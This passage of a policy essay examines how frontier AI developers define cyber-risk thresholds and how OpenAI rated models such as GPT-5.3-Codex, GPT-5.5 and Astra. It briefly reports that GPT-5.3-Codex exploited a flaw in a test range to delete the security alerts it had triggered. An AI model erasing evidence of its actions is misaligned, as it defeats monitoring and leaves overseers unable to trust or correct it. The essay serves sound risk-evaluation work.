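However, the solo run is weak evidence that the agent needed a person. Seven of the 20 people with the model also failed to reach the internal network, and an agent working alone with the same success rate would fail a single run 35% of the time. The study's main results also average over people with different amounts of experience, so they don't show how much a novice would have gained.

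Yu and colleagues chose DeepSeek's model partly because it rarely refused this kind of work on safety grounds. An attacker could choose a model for the same reason. The less direction models need, the more the outcome depends on safeguards, which only restrict the models that have them. In UK AISI's July comparison, the strongest open-weight model tested was about four months behind closed models on AISI's tasks. A novice refused by a closed model may therefore not have to wait long for an open model that can do the same work.

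## Expertise labels in safety frameworks and release decisions

The current cyber thresholds in the safety frameworks of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention a level of human skill, though attacker tiers would be an obvious way to define one. For example, a developer could promise to act once a novice with the model can do what an expert does. Google DeepMind's first framework had a threshold much like that.

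### The thresholds in 2026

The table gives the three developers' cyber thresholds. Google DeepMind's comes from Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), published in April. The others come from the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), which lists its member companies' thresholds as of January.

| Developer | Threshold | What the model can do | Words for human skill |
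|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the search for useful weaknesses and their exploitation | None |
| OpenAI | Critical | Build working zero-day exploits of every severity for many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | None |
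| Google DeepMind | Cyber uplift level 1 | Give enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | None |
| Anthropic | Cyber operations | "Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", for example by finding new chains of zero-day exploits or running large intrusions that are hard to detect | None |

A zero-day exploit is an attack on a weakness that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. A hardened target is a system with strong defences.

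The closest thing to an expertise label in these thresholds is Anthropic's word "sophisticated", which describes the attack, not the attacker. Whoever decides which attacks are sophisticated may well do so by asking how skilled a person would have to be to carry them out.

The forum classes Anthropic's wording as a capability threshold but doesn't say what Anthropic must do when a model reaches it. The forum's entry therefore leaves unclear whether Anthropic has a formal cyber threshold like those of OpenAI, which have fixed consequences.

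OpenAI does use expertise labels for other risks. Its High threshold for biological and chemical weapons concerns help to "novice" actors, and its High threshold for AI self-improvement is the ability of a good mid-career research engineer. OpenAI also had 12 experts with PhDs answer a set of biology laboratory troubleshooting questions. It uses their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as a guide to whether a model may have reached the biological and chemical threshold. It reports no comparable human scores for the cyber tests in the same system card.

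#### Other companies' thresholds

Amazon and Microsoft do mention the attacker's skill. Amazon's threshold concerns a moderately skilled attacker. At Microsoft's High level, the model gives meaningful uplift to a "low-to-medium skilled actor" planning highly destructive attacks. At its Critical level, the model lets a low-skilled attacker find and exploit major weaknesses, or lets a well-resourced expert use new strategies against hardened targets. For low-skilled attackers, the scale runs in the opposite direction from task tiers, because a less skilled user needs a more capable model.

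The Frontier Model Forum sees an emerging consensus on two thresholds, "non-expert uplift" and "autonomous cyberattack". Its table supports the second better than the first. Only two of the six companies mention the attacker's skill, and one of them, Amazon, describes a moderately skilled attacker rather than a non-expert. Google's threshold mentions uplift, but the person who benefits could be an experienced criminal. The forum based its report on discussions among experts at its member companies, so the consensus may reflect how those experts think about the risk more than what the companies have committed to in writing.

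The forum also points out that frameworks generally contain little about highly skilled, well-resourced groups, even though these groups may be able to do the most harm. A threshold that doesn't specify the attacker avoids this gap, because the developer has to act regardless of who the user is.

### OpenAI's framework since 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) limited the development and deployment of models according to their risk. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced it with a version that contains the High and Critical thresholds in the table. OpenAI (2026) still called that framework the foundation of its approach in May 2026. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would extend the framework, but the following month it judged Astra by the existing Critical threshold.

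*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls the High threshold vague and objects that it requires automation. A model could also be dangerous if it made human hackers far more effective before it could automate their work. This is a fair concern, since both of OpenAI's examples of High capability involve automation. However, the threshold's main condition is that the model removes bottlenecks, and automation is only "included" as a way to do that. OpenAI could therefore rate a model High for greatly helping people, but it would have to decide how much help was enough.

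According to the same critique, the Critical threshold sounds extremely high. OpenAI adopted the threshold and concluded less than a year and a half later that a model had reached it.

### How Google DeepMind dropped the amateur

Google DeepMind has changed the wording of its main cyber threshold twice:

| Version | Main cyber threshold | Evidence that would test it directly |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | The model can enable "an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks" | A comparison of amateurs with and without the model |
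| 2.0 (February 2025) | The model cuts the cost or resources needed for high-impact attacks by "an order of magnitude or more" | The cost of a whole attack with and without the model |
| 3.0 and 3.1 (September 2025 and April 2026) | The model gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale | An estimate of how much more harm attackers would do |

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* explained that severe attacks on important targets, such as those that disrupt critical national infrastructure, required a lot of expertise and effort, and that models could help amateurs past the difficult steps.

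Version 1.0 also had a separate autonomy level, for models that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly protected organisations. People with limited skill could already carry out such attacks, so Google included this level mainly because automation would make them cheap enough to repeat on a large scale.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) extended this reasoning about cost to severe attacks. It warned that a model could help "fairly well-resourced threat actors" attack critical businesses, governments and infrastructure with fewer resources, and so more often. In Irregular's 2024 terms, Google DeepMind's main concern moved from an expertise upgrade to a scale upgrade. Version 2.0 says that the company updated its capability levels and threat models but gives no specific reason for removing the reference to amateurs.

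A threshold defined as a tenfold cost reduction is easier to check than one defined by the phrase "sophisticated and severe". If an attack costs $1 million without a model, the model reaches the threshold when it lowers the cost to $100,000. But the cost of an attack includes much more than the hacking that CTF tasks test. If hacking accounts for half of the cost, a model that does it for free only lowers the total to $500,000, which isn't enough to reach the threshold.

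The current wording gives no number, and Google's glossary doesn't define "severe". Expected harm is the probability of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do, summed over all possible attacks. For example, a model that raised the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack from 2% to 3% would add $100 million a year in expected harm. Google measures the increase against a world without generative AI. Harm is what people ultimately care about, so this threshold is probably based on the right quantity. But it is the furthest from anything a tester can measure, because the probabilities depend on how many attackers there are, what they want and how well their targets defend themselves.

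#### What version 3.1 added

By version 3.1, Google had only one cyber threshold and no separate autonomy level. That version introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which cover risks that are significant but not severe. They apply to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, machine-learning research, and misalignment, but not to hacking. A model that helped many novices carry out moderately harmful attacks might therefore reach no level, although the attacks' combined harm could become severe. Google says it may add tracked levels for other risks.

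Other parts of the framework still use attacker tiers, but usually define them by resources instead of skill. One of the biological thresholds in version 1.0 concerned a "non-expert", while its successor in version 3.1 refers to "low to medium resourced actors". For models that have reached the cyber threshold, Google now recommends a security level designed to prevent theft by insiders and well-resourced groups outside government, but not by the strongest states. A higher level would slow innovation, and Google expects automated defence to reduce the damage from a theft.

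### How OpenAI rated four models

OpenAI's thresholds contain no expertise labels, but the evidence for its ratings has often included them. The table gives four of the ratings and what seems to have mattered most in each:

| Model | Cyber rating | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | Low | Probably contest tasks in three expertise tiers |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | Treated as High | Three tests together, especially the cyber range |
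| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | High, not Critical | Open-ended research on real software |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Critical | Working attacks on real, hardened software |

No score automatically determines a model's rating or release. A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, with oversight from a committee of the board. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group also assesses the risk that would remain with the safeguards in place. A model that reaches a threshold can therefore still be released.

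#### GPT-4o

GPT-4o's low rating is the clearest case in which results by tier could be the main evidence for a rating. Contest tasks are well suited to testing a weak model, because a model that can't solve prepared exercises with a known solution is unlikely to succeed against a real system, which may have no exploitable vulnerability.

#### GPT-5.3-Codex

By December 2025, OpenAI expected its models to reach the High threshold soon. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that the company was planning as though each new model could reach it. Two months later, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI treated as High.

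OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains the decision in some detail. OpenAI studied past incidents that had caused severe harm and found that the attackers had always needed three skills, so it chose a test for each:

- Professional CTF tasks tested whether the model could find and exploit weaknesses.
- CVE-Bench, a set of known weaknesses in web applications, tested consistency.
- OpenAI's cyber range tested whole attacks.

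A model had to pass all three before OpenAI would consider it High, but passing them was "necessary but not sufficient". GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold, but could no longer rule it out, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

The professional CTF score can't explain the change in rating, because GPT-5.2-Codex had the same score and OpenAI had not rated it High. The cyber range results did improve, from eight of 15 scenarios to 12. Four of the scenarios were new, and GPT-5.2-Codex failed all four. On the 11 older scenarios, the results improved only from eight to ten.

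OpenAI says GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency, but it succeeded on CVE-Bench 87% of the time, compared with 90% for the newer model. OpenAI ran 34 tasks three times each, so the difference was about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be due to chance. If CVE-Bench decided the matter, the pass mark must have been between two nearly equal scores. More likely, OpenAI's staff also judged consistency from the way the model worked through the range. The company doesn't appear to have published its pass marks, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

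The staff's reading of the attempts mattered. In one scenario, earlier models had succeeded only when OpenAI gave them key technical details, while GPT-5.3-Codex worked these out by itself. In another, it exploited an oversight in the test system to delete the alerts it had set off. After OpenAI fixed the oversight, the model failed the scenario. The company regarded the exploit as realistic behaviour, but a pass-or-fail score would have recorded only the failure.

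Some evidence also weighed against a High rating. The model solved none of Irregular's long attack scenarios, and OpenAI's range had no active defenders. OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" High capability, which fits this mixed evidence better than saying the model had reached the threshold.

#### Why low scores are more informative than high ones

A model with High capability should almost always pass a test of basic hacking skills, so failing the test is strong evidence that the model is below the threshold. Passing is weaker evidence that the model has reached the threshold, because many models below it can pass too.

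Suppose that before testing there is a 30% chance that a model is High. A High model would pass the test 95% of the time, and a model below the threshold would pass 40% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model is High after a pass is

(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.40) ≈ 50%.

After a failure, the chance is about 3%, so the failure is much more conclusive than the pass. If weaker models improve until 90% of them also pass, the tier is saturated, and a pass raises the chance only from 30% to 31%.

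The numbers are invented, but OpenAI's tests worked similarly. The professional CTF tasks had scripted solutions and isolated systems, and did not require the model to organise a campaign or adapt to defenders. Even a perfect score would therefore leave much of what the High threshold requires untested.

A low score can also understate a model's ability, because the tester may have allowed too few tokens or attempts, or the model may have refused the task. OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound on what a model could do with better tools or prompts. Low CTF scores are also weaker evidence that a model is below Google's threshold than that it is below OpenAI's. This is because a model that can't hack by itself might still help criminals do severe harm by writing convincing messages to thousands of victims.

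The Frontier Model Forum published its report eight days after the GPT-5.3-Codex system card and takes a similar view of the evidence. It says that a single evaluation is unlikely to show clearly whether a model has crossed a threshold, so developers should combine several kinds of evidence. It doesn't know which combination would be enough. As strong indicators, it suggests testing whether a model can do five things much better than existing resources can:

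- plan an attack
- find a new zero-day exploit
- develop complex malware
- gain greater access within a system
- attack a hardened target autonomously

None of the five refers to a level of human expertise. Because the comparison is with existing resources, solving a difficult task also isn't enough if ordinary software could solve it.

Google DeepMind uses easier tests as an early warning. In version 3.1 of its safety framework, a model that reaches an "alert threshold" might reach a critical level before the next full assessment, so Google analyzes it more closely, as it did with Gemini 3 Pro. If Google finds that the model is still far from the critical level, it may change the alert threshold. This is sensible when the old tasks have become too easy, but a developer could also do it to put off a difficult decision. Outsiders would need to see the reasons for each change to know whether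 it was justified.

#### GPT-5.5

By April 2026, OpenAI had positive evidence of High capability. In an internal test called VulnLMP, GPT-5.5 spent several days looking for unknown weaknesses in widely used software, including browsers. It found credible weaknesses and in some cases gained limited control over a program's behavior, but it never produced a complete working exploit by itself. According to OpenAI, it was good at searching widely but poor at judging which leads deserved more work.

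OpenAI treated this as important evidence that GPT-5.5 was at the High level and as evidence that it was not at Critical. The cyber range and the professional CTF tasks could not have distinguished High from Critical, because GPT-5.5 scored close to the maximum on both evaluations.

Outside testers gave different impressions of how much the model had improved. The model scored well above GPT-5.4 on UK AISI's expert-level tasks, but CAISI's specialists, who probed it by hand, saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex. Irregular thought the model might "remove some existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", which is almost exactly OpenAI's definition of High. All three findings are consistent with a High rating, but only Irregular's addresses the threshold directly.

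UK AISI's result also shows the danger of reading a tier as a threshold. To reach Critical, OpenAI's highest rating, a model must be able to break into many hardened systems using weaknesses that nobody has found before, which most human experts can't do. A model could therefore solve 90% of expert-level tasks, as GPT-5.5 did, without reaching Critical.

#### Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, citing early test results and experts' assessments. It immediately paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that the model did meet the Critical threshold, and the system card confirmed this two days later.

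The automated tests alone would have been weak evidence for the rating. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected that some of the vulnerabilities were in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the vulnerability it was given, then used another published one from memory. OpenAI built a second version of the benchmark from 20 more recently published vulnerabilities. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two previously unknown vulnerabilities.

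The strongest evidence came from tests on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the work. Astra could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. It first broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the defences in the public release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public release. It gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

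This evidence matches the threshold much more closely than any tier score does, because Astra did what the threshold describes. OpenAI still had to use judgement, since the threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems and it describes two targets in these tests. It must have decided that success on both, together with its other results, showed a general ability.

Irregular reached a more cautious conclusion, having seen no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Its FrontierCyber test groups challenges by predicted difficulty:

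| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

If OpenAI had required success in the top tier, Astra would not have qualified as Critical, which OpenAI's own tests suggest would have been a mistake. The results may differ because of the targets, the time allowed or what each organisation counts as hardened, but one complete attack on a hardened system is better evidence than failure on seven Elite challenges.

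The tiers also ranked the challenges poorly by difficulty. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, and Sol's success rate was slightly higher on hard challenges than on easy ones. The predictions are partly guesses, and a developer would be unwise to base a safety decision on them.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September despite the Critical rating because it judged that the safeguards reduced the risk enough. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for prohibited cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.
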